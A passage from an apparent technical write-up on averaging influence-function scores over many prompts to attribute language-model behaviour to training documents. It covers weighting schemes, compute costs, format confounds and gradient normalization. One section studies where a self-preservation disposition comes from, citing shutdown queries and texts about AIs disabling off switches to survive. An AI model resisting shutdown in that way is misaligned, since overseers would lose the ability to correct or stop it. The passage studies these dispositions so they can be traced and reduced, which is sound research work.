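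Any weighted mean also needs only one query gradient, since $\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{I}_{f_i}(z)$ is the influence score for the query gradient $\sum_i w_i q_i$. The weights can be negative. For example, to attribute the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, one subtracts the mean query gradient of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. The weights only have to be the same for every training document.

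Dividing each query gradient by its length before averaging, so that no prompt dominates through size alone, therefore also gives a weighted mean, with $w_i=1/(n\lVert q_i\rVert)$. Normalizing after averaging doesn't affect the ranking, according to Bergson's *Pipeline Concepts* documentation page, because it rescales every score by the same factor. In the worked example, all three query gradients have length $\sqrt{10}$, so normalizing each one doesn't change the ranking either.

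Cosine scores with a curvature correction need a little more computation. Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* describes multiplying both the query gradients and the document gradients by $H^{-1/2}$, then dividing each by its new length. One can still average the normalized queries into one vector, but computing their lengths takes a separate curvature product for each query. Dividing by a document's length doesn't interfere with the averaging, because it rescales that document's whole row of the attribution matrix by one number.

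A sum of z-scores looks less promising, because a z-score compares a document with all the others. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of column $i$ across the training documents. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathcal{I}_{f_i}(z)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathcal{I}_{f_i}(z)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The last sum is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on a weighted sum of scores with weights $1/\sigma_i$. In the worked example, the standard deviations are about 2.17, 3 and 1.30, and the combined gradient is roughly $(1.57,\,1.39,\,1.00,\,2.31)$. Document A stays first with 3.13, and C is last with 0.77. D (2.31) now ranks above B (1.39) because the scores in the third column vary least and so get the most weight.

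The $\sigma_i$ are hard to find before the main pass. One could estimate them from a random sample of documents, but a few extreme scores can dominate the spread of a column. Grosse and colleagues fitted a power law to the highest scores for their shutdown query, and the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation. An estimate from a sample may therefore depend heavily on which documents with extreme scores it includes.

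A document's maximum score across prompts cannot be computed from a single gradient. Any score computed from one gradient changes sign when the document's favored parameter change is reversed, but a maximum need not. Document C has a maximum of 6, and reversing its row gives −6, 6 and 0, which also has a maximum of 6. The weights also differ between documents, because each document gets its score from the prompt where it scores highest. Bergson has a scoring mode of this kind, which compares every training document with its most similar query. In the example, that mode would rank C first, although C's mean is zero. Computing a maximum requires every entry of the attribution matrix, though a program can discard each row after finding its largest entry.

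Rank sums and votes need every document's score on each prompt, because a document's rank depends on the scores of the others. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proposes both as alternatives to averaging, on the grounds that averaging lets opposite scores cancel and large scores overshadow the rest. In its voting scheme, each validation example gives $k$ votes to the training example at one end of its ranking, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. Both schemes also skip validation examples that the model gets wrong. Unlike ranking, this step could be done within a mean by giving those examples zero weight.

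Researchers who select training data often prefer such rules to averages. *ICONS* (2025), which selects data for vision-language models, uses a majority vote across tasks because the spread of influence scores differed more than sixfold between two of its tasks. In pilot experiments for *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), the best rule was to take the highest-scoring document for each query in turn until the dataset was full. Averaging scores across tasks did worse overall. Voting and taking turns help someone building a training set cover every task, but they don't estimate how much the behavior rate would change if a document were missing. The mean score does estimate the change in the average measurement.

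### What each stage costs

For $n$ queries and $N$ training documents, the table compares the work needed for the mean alone with the work needed for the full attribution matrix.

| Stage | Mean only | Every column |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the curvature | Once per model | Once per model |
| Query gradients | $n$, added into one vector | $n$, kept separately |
| Inverse-curvature products | 1 | $n$ |
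| Training gradients | $N$ | $N$ |
| Dot products | $N$ | $nN$ |

*Concept Influence* estimates the curvature from 5,000 training examples by default and saves the result to disk for later runs. Computing the query gradients for 500 prompts with ten sampled responses each takes 5,000 forward and backward passes, far fewer than a million training documents would need. Averaging does not reduce the number of passes, but it reduces the memory needed. *Concept Influence* ranks the sampled responses by how strongly they show the trait and adds the gradients of the top ones to a running average, so it never stores all the gradients at once.

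Older iterative solvers need a separate run to compute the inverse-curvature product for each measurement, so averaging 500 queries into one measurement avoids 499 runs. Averaging saves less computation with EK-FAC, because each product takes only a few matrix multiplications.

The training gradients usually take the most compute. A program that handled 500 prompts one after another would compute every training document's gradient 500 times. Averaging over the prompts needs only one pass over the training data, but so does query batching, which Grosse and colleagues introduced. Because a document's gradient does not depend on the query, a program can hold many curvature-corrected query gradients in memory, compute each document's gradient once, and take its dot product with all of them.

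The additional dot products take little time. By a common rule of thumb, a forward and backward pass takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, while a dot product takes two per parameter. Computing the gradient of a 512-token document therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 1,500 dot products, and keeping 100 columns would add around 7% to that arithmetic.

Memory is the main obstacle to keeping a separate gradient for each query. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at half precision (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*), so a hundred query gradients would take 1.6 TB, while their mean takes 16 GB. Grosse and colleagues approximated each query gradient with rank-32 matrices, which let them keep hundreds in memory with negligible error in the scores.

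MAGIC differentiates exactly through training. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, trained 400 further models on altered data, and compared the outcomes with the predictions of four methods for 50 separate queries. The mean rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE (which approximates the same calculation using a few checkpoints), 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar (which compresses its gradients). Bergson's documentation estimates that EK-FAC and TrackStar take as much compute as one to two training runs, and MAGIC as much as three to five. MAGIC works backward through the whole training run from one query loss, so each additional column requires another backward pass of that length. Averaging the prompts before attribution can therefore make an otherwise infeasible MAGIC calculation feasible.

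### Stored and compressed gradients

Anyone who plans to study several behaviors can compute the training gradients once and save them. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) did this with LoGra, a method that projects each gradient onto far fewer coordinates. *LoRIF* reports that scoring hundreds of queries against LoGra's stored gradients for GPT2-small took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading the gradients from disk. Replacing the queries with their mean would still have required loading the gradients, so it could have saved at most about eight seconds. LoRIF's own method stores each layer's projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices, which cut the total to 11 seconds, and a curvature approximation that takes less computation cut it to 7.

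The faster methods are less accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes when they retrain on random subsets of the data. In *LoRIF*'s experiments on GPT2-small, EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours because it recomputed the training gradients. The best LoRIF setting reached 0.34 in under five minutes, using 511 GiB of stored gradients. A setting that used 4 GiB reached 0.14 in three seconds.

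Heo and colleagues compress further by projecting each training gradient onto the directions that carry the most information about influence, then keeping only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per weight matrix. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces the storage for each training example from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested, even when those used 16 times as much storage. For the larger models, they could only check agreement with EK-FAC's rankings, so any errors in EK-FAC itself remain.

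A more drastic way to reduce computation is to ignore most of the network. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) compresses only the gradient at the output layer, on the grounds that the structure relevant to influence is concentrated there. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread evenly across layers on average, and that the middle layers respond to more abstract patterns. If they are right, a method limited to the output layer may miss documents that affect a general tendency but share little wording with the responses.

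Even a compressed store requires computing every training gradient once. Heo and colleagues measured 0.247 seconds per example on a single GPU for the 32-billion-parameter model, so a million examples would take nearly three days.

Compression can also break the equality between the mean of the scores and the score of the mean. Projecting gradients onto fixed directions is linear, so it preserves the equality. Heo and colleagues round the training gradients but not the query gradients, so their scores remain exactly linear in the query. LoRIF, however, also reduces query gradients to low rank, as does the batching method of Grosse and colleagues. Averaging gradients and then reducing the rank generally gives a different result from reducing the rank first. For example, if three prompts have rank-one gradients in unrelated directions, their mean has rank three, and a rank-one approximation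 loses part of it. This error can be avoided by leaving the mean uncompressed, which is practical for a single vector, or by scoring the prompts separately and averaging the scores.

### When to keep every column

With query batching or a gradient store, computing the full attribution matrix usually takes little more work than computing the mean. For a million documents and 500 prompts, the matrix takes up only 2 GB at four bytes per score, compared with 4 MB for the mean. Kronfluence, a software package for EK-FAC, returns the whole matrix from its pairwise scoring function. Storing only the mean makes more sense when each column requires its own backward pass through training, or when the query gradients are too large to hold at once and too hard to compress.

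Document C, with scores of 6, −6 and 0, has the same mean as a document that has no effect on any prompt, and B, with scores of 3, 0 and 0, has the same mean as one that scores 1 on every prompt. If the judge is later found to have misread the responses to one prompt, removing that prompt from the average requires its scores. Computing them takes another pass over the training data unless someone has stored the gradients. The same applies to trying different weights or checking how much the ranking depends on a few prompts.

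A check that needs less compute is to rank documents by the mean and then compute individual scores for only the top thousand. This shows whether each one ranks highly because of many prompts or just one. It would miss C, because a document whose large effects cancel doesn't make the top thousand.

The individual query gradients are still worth saving if there is room for them. Bergson's *Gradient Collection* describes how to build an index with one gradient per query and decide at the scoring stage whether to score the queries individually or average them. If there isn't room, one can divide the prompts into, say, ten groups by topic or framing and save the mean gradient of each. If the groups are the same size, the average of the ten resulting columns is still the overall mean. Differences between groups remain visible, but opposite effects within a group still cancel.

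## Which documents rise and fall when prompts are averaged

In the worked example above, the documents rank C, B, A on the first prompt alone, but A, B, C on the average of the three prompts. C drops because its effects on the first two prompts cancel. B's score also falls, because B affects only one prompt and each additional prompt dilutes that effect.

To see how strong the dilution is, split each query gradient into two parts. Let $s$ be the average query gradient over the whole distribution of prompts, and let $u_i$ be whatever is left over for prompt $i$:

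$$q_i=s+u_i\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\bar q=s+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

The shared component $s$ is the same for every prompt, and the peculiar components $u_i$ average to zero over the distribution by construction. A document's score on prompt $i$ is the sum of a shared score from $s$ and a peculiar score from $u_i$. If the prompts are independent draws, averaging over $n$ prompts leaves the shared score unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the peculiar score by $\sqrt n$. If we added more prompts like the three in the example, each with its own parameter, A's mean would stay at 2 while B's would fall as $3/n$, reaching 0.03 at a hundred prompts.

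With a large training set, a small effect shared across prompts is hard to detect from one prompt. Suppose one document adds 0.5 to the score on every prompt, and a million others have no shared effect but have scores that vary independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. If those scores follow a normal distribution, about 300,000 documents outrank the first one on any single prompt, and the highest of them scores about 4.9. Averaging over a hundred prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the highest chance score to about 0.49, so the first document ranks at or near the top. Real influence scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so distinguishing that document from the others would probably take more than a hundred prompts.

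Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, use the same model for gradients scaled to unit length. They write $c$ for the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples from one dataset, which in this model is also the share of a single gradient's squared length that belongs to the shared component. For a mean of $n$ gradients, it follows that the share is

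$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

In the worked example $c=0.1$, and the formula gives a share of 25% for three prompts. This matches the mean query gradient $(1,1,1,1)$, which has a quarter of its squared length in the first coordinate. With a hundred prompts the share would be 92%, or 50% if $c$ were 0.01. The formula also assumes that the prompts' peculiar components are independent. Paraphrases of one scenario have much of their peculiar component in common, so a hundred prompts made by paraphrasing ten scenarios ten times each may raise the share little more than ten independent prompts would.

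### The shutdown query and an averaged measure

The passage on Anglican bishops was typical of the 810-million-parameter model's top 20 sequences for the shutdown query of Grosse and colleagues. Another was a news item whose writer thought an Israeli coalition government had no right to "continue existing" because it had lost its majority. Documents like these should rank lower in an average over many differently worded refusals.

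In part of that experiment, Grosse and colleagues varied the wording by translating the query into Korean and Turkish. They took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the original query and measured their influence on the translations. For the smallest model it was close to zero, so each sequence would keep only about a third of its score in an average over the three versions. The influence on the translations grew with model size, so the 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences would lose less.

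The larger model's top sequences were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often with some wish to survive. A single query can therefore surface such themes if the model is large enough. However, Grosse and colleagues filtered out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences reflect an error in the method or real influence. The filter probably makes the lists look more thematic, but it can't explain the difference between the two models, since they applied it to both.

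A measure of self-preservation would average over many situations, such as a planned replacement by a newer model, an account migration, or an agent learning that its access will end. Two other queries from the same experiments suggest how the ranking might change. In one, the assistant plans paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would, and in the other it describes its goals as gaining power and surviving. For both, the 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, whereas those for the shutdown query were mostly fiction. An average over all three would favor documents that are influential for each. One candidate is an article from the goals query, which explains that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. Grosse and colleagues ranked documents for each query separately, so it is unknown whether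 this article would rank above the novel about Hal.

They also computed influence on the pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the completions. They say the results concern how the model became able to produce such a response before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it. An averaged measure computed the same way would have the same limit.

### What else the prompts have in common

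Averaging keeps everything the queries have in common, which may include more than the disposition. Refusals may also share an apologetic opening, a length of two or three sentences, a formal register and the layout of a chat transcript. If the behavior is harmful advice, every completion also gives advice, so a document that only teaches the model to answer personal questions with recommendations will score well on all of them.

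Suppose the model in the worked example has a fifth parameter, which controls the register of the response, and each query gradient has a 2 in that coordinate. Document E, a set of formal letters on unrelated subjects, favors the parameter change $(0,0,0,0,1.5)$. It scores 3 on every prompt, so it ranks above document A, which scores 2. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct this ranking, because E's mean would stay at 3. It would only make the estimate of the shared component, which includes register, more precise.

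Kim and colleagues measured how much answer format can contribute. In ordinary benchmarks, format and subject go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so a gradient that responds to knowledge and one that responds to lettered options would select the same examples. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the questions of five benchmarks (open-domain trivia, reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics, science questions and predicting the output of code) in seven answer formats. Two formats require a binary judgment (true/false or yes/no), four require a choice among four options (labeled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and one requires an answer in JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets, in which the same task appears in different formats and the same format appears across different tasks.

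For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that two datasets would not look alike just because both contain the token "B". They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from two datasets and divided the result by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. This division, called disattenuation, corrects for noise in individual gradients and recovers the cosine between the two shared components.

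The disattenuated cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in a shared format, and near 0 for the same benchmark in formats from different classes. The 280 dataset pairs that shared neither task nor format class served as a reference for zero, with a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining through the later stages of fine-tuning.

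The correction matters especially for averaged queries. Two individual gradients may have a raw cosine far below 0.4, because most of each gradient is specific to its example. Averaging more examples from each dataset shrinks these specific parts, and the cosine between the two mean gradients approaches the disattenuated value. Averaging therefore makes the effect of format stand out more, because format is among the things that the examples share.

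### Does format affect which documents a method selects?

The cosines compare whole datasets, but attribution depends on which individual documents rank highest. Kim and colleagues therefore also examined data selected by LESS, which ranks fine-tuning examples by the cosine between their gradients and those of a target benchmark, summed over several checkpoints. LESS's developers say that gradients identify examples that involve the reasoning skills a target requires, not just examples with a similar surface form. For each of three targets, they released the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The pool contained no data from any of the targets.

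Each selection over-represented its target's answer format. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, answers with written-out reasoning were 2.4 times as common, or 1.7 times if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source counts as written-out reasoning. For TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

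Letter answers were 3.7 times as frequent in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but they make up only 0.9% of the pool, so they would be about 3% of the selection. The change in absolute terms was bigger for long free-form answers, which are 68% of the pool but, at a fifth of their usual frequency, only around 14% of the selection, so LESS seems mainly to have avoided long answers for MMLU.

These results may not fully carry over to dispositions. The cosine experiment used supervised examples, many with answers of only a word or a letter, so the loss covered little besides the format. Refusals and pleas for survival are longer and have more content that can affect the gradient. The benchmarks were all English question answering, JSON was the only structured format, and the researchers chose the format classes themselves. They also measured cosines without a curvature correction, which might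 matter. Grosse and colleagues found that for the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences by plain dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, whereas the top sequences by EK-FAC at least shared tokens with it.

A high score for a document in the right format may also be correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, and they present their results as a challenge to the semantic interpretation of the gradient, not to the measured gains. If the measurement function is the log-probability of a letter, documents that teach the model to answer with letters do raise it. *LoRIF* gives a related reason not to judge a ranking by whether its top documents look relevant. In a test on OLMo-3 7B, retrieval by similarity of internal representations found examples that looked related to the query, but one more training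 step on those examples raised the probability of the target text less than a step on examples chosen with gradients.

### Evidence that content is shared too

Other results suggest that the shared component can include more than format. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another question from the same task, such as finding the slope between two points. This did not hold for factual questions, for which the models relied on mostly distinct sets of documents.

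Questions about slopes have a large shared component, but questions about unrelated facts have hardly any, so an average over factual questions would mostly add up separate lists of documents. Nobody can tell in advance which case a disposition such as self-preservation resembles, but one can check by correlating the columns of the attribution matrix across documents. High correlations would suggest a large shared component.

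A high correlation doesn't show what the prompts share, because questions about slopes also resemble each other in wording and in the layout of their solutions. The top-ranked documents are better evidence. Ruis and colleagues found that, for most slope questions, code or mathematics setting out the procedure appears several times in the top 0.002% of the ranking. Code looks quite different from a worked answer in prose, so shared format is unlikely to explain why it ranks so high.

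Kim and colleagues argue that such findings don't contradict theirs, because the influence of pretraining documents on generated text is a different quantity from the similarity between fine-tuning examples. Their statistic also averages the cosine over all pairs of examples, whereas studies of influential documents look at the tiny fraction ranked highest. The average could be near zero even if a few documents closely matched a query's content. Format seems the bigger worry when attributing behavior to a fine-tuning set full of short, uniform answers. Thematic matches seem more likely with a varied pretraining corpus and a large model.

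### Varying the prompts and subtracting matched responses

One way to reduce the influence of format is to vary it within the prompt set, so that the prompts don't all share it. If the queries use $F$ formats equally often, and the formats affect unrelated parameters, a document that matches only one format keeps $1/F$ of its score. This reduction depends on the number of formats, not the number of prompts, so five hundred prompts in two formats only halve the document's score. The same applies to topic, length and register. But some features are inseparable from the behavior. For example, measuring harmful advice requires responses that give advice.

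Such features call for a comparison. For each prompt, one takes a response $y_i^+$ that shows the behavior and a response $y_i^-$ that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible, and attributes the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$q_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)$$

In the example with five parameters, the gradient of a compliant response in the same formal register would also have a 2 in the fifth coordinate. Subtracting this gradient sets that coordinate to 0, and document E's score falls from 3 to 0. Since both responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction also removes some of what is specific to the prompt's topic.

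The score-weighted gradient already contrasts responses to the same prompt, but the sampled responses are not matched on features other than the trait. A refusal is often much shorter than the answer it replaces, so documents that teach brevity could still receive positive scores. Another way to try to separate the trait from such features is to measure it by a direction in the model's activations, as *Concept Influence* does.

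*Under the Influence* tests whether influence scores find the training text that has a given property, and how much subtraction helps. It splits a corpus into sentences with the property and sentences without it, then trains one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. It keeps only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. For those items, we can be fairly confident that the ability came from the removed sentences. It then checks how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item have the property.

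The properties were facts and four grammatical patterns, and each correct test sentence had one or more incorrect counterparts. When the incorrect sentence's influence was subtracted, up to 86% of the top ten had the property for sentences such as "There are few cars" (versus "There are all cars"). The figure was at most 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation. It was at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which keyword matching found perfectly. For facts, it reached 35% in one corpus and 26% in another.

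Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Subtraction was essential to find the right sentences for reflexives and for words that need a negation. For the other two grammatical patterns and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave a ranking fairly similar to the one from subtraction.

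Subtracting one completion from another leaves differences in wording as well as in meaning. The difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" contains the fact, but it also contains the word "France". In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Comparing a refusal with a compliant answer has the same problem, because the difference includes the phrase "I can't" as well as the decision to refuse. Using several differently worded pairs per prompt should help, as long as the wording varies independently of the behavior. *Under the Influence* ranked sentences separately for each item, so it does not test whether averaging would change these percentages. It also used small models and a single random seed.

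Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined subtraction with averaging. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, their measurement function averaged over 307 to 462 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, giving more weight to pairs where the model only weakly preferred the correct sentence. They excluded training sentences that directly contained the phenomenon and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. The keyword overlap between these sentences and the test pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences matched for length and word frequency. But for the 11 phenomena where structure could be compared, the selected sentences met the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

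Retraining supports the ranking. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing the matched random sentences, and this held for every phenomenon in all five models. The median loss was 11.4 points on the phenomenon the sentences were selected for, but only 0.3 points on another phenomenon. If the measurement had mainly picked up what all the test pairs have in common, removing those sentences should have damaged the other phenomena too.

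This is the best evidence so far that an averaged, matched measurement can find documents related to a general pattern. But grammatical competence is not a disposition, and the models had only 67 million parameters. The held-out pairs came from the same templates as the scoring pairs, and Dai and colleagues note that the effect may be limited to those templates for phenomena the models had barely learned.

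No published study appears to have directly compared the ranking from a single prompt with the ranking from an average over many, for the same model and training data. The claim that averaging favors documents behind the general tendency therefore rests on the algebra and on indirect evidence. In the closest experiment, Paulo and colleagues ran attribution with 22, 36 or 44 questions and got similar results when they trained on different parts of the ranking. But all three rankings are averages. If the cosine between query gradients were 0.1, the shared component would make up 10% of the gradient's squared length with one question, 71% of the mean gradient's squared length with 22, and 83% with 44. Results with 22 and 44 questions would then be similar even if a single question gave a very different ranking. A direct test would be to remove the top documents from each kind of ranking, retrain,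 and compare the behavior rates on prompts that neither ranking had used.

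## Prompts and documents with very large gradients

The formula for how quickly averaging brings out the shared component assumed that query gradients have equal length. Real query gradients can differ greatly in length, and the mean then mostly reflects the longest ones. Suppose the third query gradient in the worked example becomes ten times as long, from $(1,0,0,3)$ to $(10,0,0,30)$. The mean query gradient changes from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(4,1,1,10)$. Document A, which raises refusal on all three prompts, now scores 8. Document D, which affects only the third prompt, scores 10 and now ranks first.

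A training document with a large gradient can also rank high for every query. In the example with the original three query gradients, we can add a fifth parameter that affects none of the three prompts. Training on a new document F pushes the parameters by $(3,0,0,0,40)$. F scores 3 on each prompt, so it ranks above A on every prompt and on any weighted mean with positive weights. Rescaling the queries therefore can't move F below A, even though nearly all of F's gradient is unrelated to refusal.

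Both rankings are arithmetically correct. If the gradients are accurate, removing D would lower the average measurement more than removing A in the first case, and removing F would do the same in the second. Whether to shrink a large gradient depends on why it is large and on what the ranking is for.

### Why gradient lengths differ

One cause of large gradients is that the model gave the correct token a low probability. Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a score for every possible token. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. At $p=0.99$ the derivative is −0.01, and at $p=0.01$ it is −0.99. Every parameter's gradient is computed from the derivatives with respect to the scores, so confidently predicted tokens usually contribute little, while typos, rare names and wrong labels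 contribute a lot. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves that for a model with a single output and common loss functions, a lower loss always means a derivative at the output that is smaller in magnitude, but there are exceptions for models with many outputs.

The size of a query's gradient also depends on how surprising the completion is to the model. A hand-written plea for survival that the model would almost never produce has a larger gradient than a typical response sampled from the model. Hand-written completions can therefore dominate a prompt set that mixes them with sampled ones.

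The other main cause is the number of tokens. Suppose each of a text's $T$ tokens has a gradient made up of a common part $a$ and independent noise with expected squared length $\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of the text's gradient is then

$$T^2\lVert a\rVert^2+T\sigma^2\ \text{ if one sums over tokens,}\qquad \lVert a\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\ \text{ if one averages.}$$

With $\lVert a\rVert=1$ and $\sigma^2=99$, a one-token text has a gradient of length 10 whether token gradients are summed or averaged. A hundred-token text has a gradient of length about 141 with summing and 1.4 with averaging. Longer texts therefore tend to have larger gradients with summing and smaller ones with averaging.

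Both effects occur in practice. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) average over tokens, and gradients in their fine-tuning data shrink sharply as completions get longer. They sketch a noise model like the one above to explain this, but doubt that the noise is independent, since neighboring tokens are related. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) sum over tokens, and their searches often return long, irrelevant passages unless they normalize.

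Whether to sum or average a training document's token gradients depends on the training loss. If training averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, every token counts equally, so a long document changes the parameters more and its token gradients should be summed. If training first averages within each example, a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer, so each example's token gradients should be averaged. Using the wrong convention gives wrong influence scores, and it should be corrected before considering any normalization.

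For queries, whether to sum or average over tokens depends on the stand-in for the behavior rate. The score-weighted gradient requires a sum, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by length would give short responses extra weight, and the result would no longer be the gradient of the rate. Fixed completions also allow the average log-probability per token, which prevents a 200-token refusal from outweighing a 10-token one merely because it is longer.

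### Limiting the weight of one prompt

If some query gradients are still much longer than others, one can put a cap $c$ on their length or rescale each one to length 1:

$$\bar q_{\text{clip}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\lVert q_i\rVert}\Big)\,q_i\qquad\qquad \bar q_{\text{unit}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i}{\lVert q_i\rVert}$$

Other remedies work on the scores. Summing z-scores divides each column of the attribution matrix by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A trimmed mean drops the $m$ lowest and $m$ highest of each document's $n$ scores and averages the rest. A document's rank sum is the number of documents that score lower than it, summed over prompts. A positional vote gives $k$ votes to each prompt's top document, $k-1$ to the next, and so on. The table shows the results of several of these rules for documents A to D when the third query gradient is ten times its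 original length.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean with query gradients capped at length 10 | 3.44 | 1 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Mean with unit-length query gradients | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sum of z-scores (without the constant) | 3.13 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score at each end | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank sum | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

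Every rule except the plain mean ranks A first, but the scores measure different things. Capping gradients or scaling them to unit length gives a weighted mean, so the score still estimates how removing a document would change the measurement, which is now $\frac1n\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$ with weights fixed at the current parameters. With unit-length gradients, the score measures the change on each prompt relative to how sensitive that prompt is to small changes in the parameters. Capping changes the weights only of prompts whose gradients exceed the cap, so it is the milder choice when a few prompts are extreme and the rest look reasonable.

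The same holds for z-scores, but with a different measure of length. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the document gradients, then $\sigma_i^2=q_i^\top H^{-1}CH^{-1}q_i$. Many approximations treat $C$ and $H$ as roughly equal. Then $\sigma_i\approx\sqrt{q_i^\top H^{-1}q_i}$, and dividing by it roughly gives each query unit length after the curvature correction. A query of ordinary length can still have a large $\sigma_i$ if it points in a direction where the document gradients vary a lot.

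A trimmed mean describes a document's effect on the prompts where that effect is more typical. It may drop different prompts for different documents, so it does not estimate the change in any single measurement. In the example, it gives documents B and D a score of zero, although each has a real effect on one prompt. If 5% of the prompts mention a shutdown and a document affects only those, trimming 10% at each end would hide that effect completely.

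Rank sums discard the size of the effects and depend on which other documents are compared. D has a higher rank sum than B in the table only because C outscores B on the first prompt. Without C, B and D would tie, although neither document's effect on the model would have changed. A positional vote has the same dependence and also ignores documents that never reach the top $k$ on any prompt. Both methods can find documents that rank near the top on many prompts, but neither predicts how far the behavior rate would fall if those documents were removed.

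### When a prompt's large gradient should stay

Differences in length between score-weighted gradients are partly intended. When two prompts have equally long log-odds gradients, the score-weighted gradient is longer for a prompt where the behavior is uncertain than for one where it is almost sure to occur or not occur. Scaling all the gradients to length 1 removes this information and gives a ranking closer to the one for the mean log-odds.

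Rescaling gradients to unit length can also magnify sampling noise. If ten sampled responses to a prompt include nine refusals and one compliant answer, the estimated gradient depends heavily on the wording of the compliant answer. Rescaling gives this noisy estimate as much weight as one from a prompt with five refusals and five compliant answers. If all ten responses are refusals or all ten are compliant, the centered gradient is zero and cannot be rescaled.

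Removing differences in gradient length is easier to justify when they come from something unrelated to the behavior, such as garbled text in a few completions. Even then, it is better to fix or drop the faulty queries, because normalization gives a garbled completion the same weight as a good one.

It also matters whether the query gradients are averaged before or after taking the cosine, and published descriptions of LESS differ on this. Xia and colleagues average the query gradients within each subtask and then take the cosine between that average and a training example's update, so a large query gradient still dominates its subtask. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes LESS as computing a separate cosine for every pair of query and training example. Averaging those cosines would give each query equal weight, apart from differences between checkpoints. Knowing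 that a ranking uses cosine similarity is therefore not enough to tell whether one prompt could have dominated it.

### Selection experiments with z-scores, ranks and votes

*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested z-scores as part of a selection method called BIDS. They chose fine-tuning examples for seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction following, using the same number of validation questions from each. Their scores were the cosine similarities from LESS, which don't depend on gradient length, so its effect was gone before the z-scores were computed.

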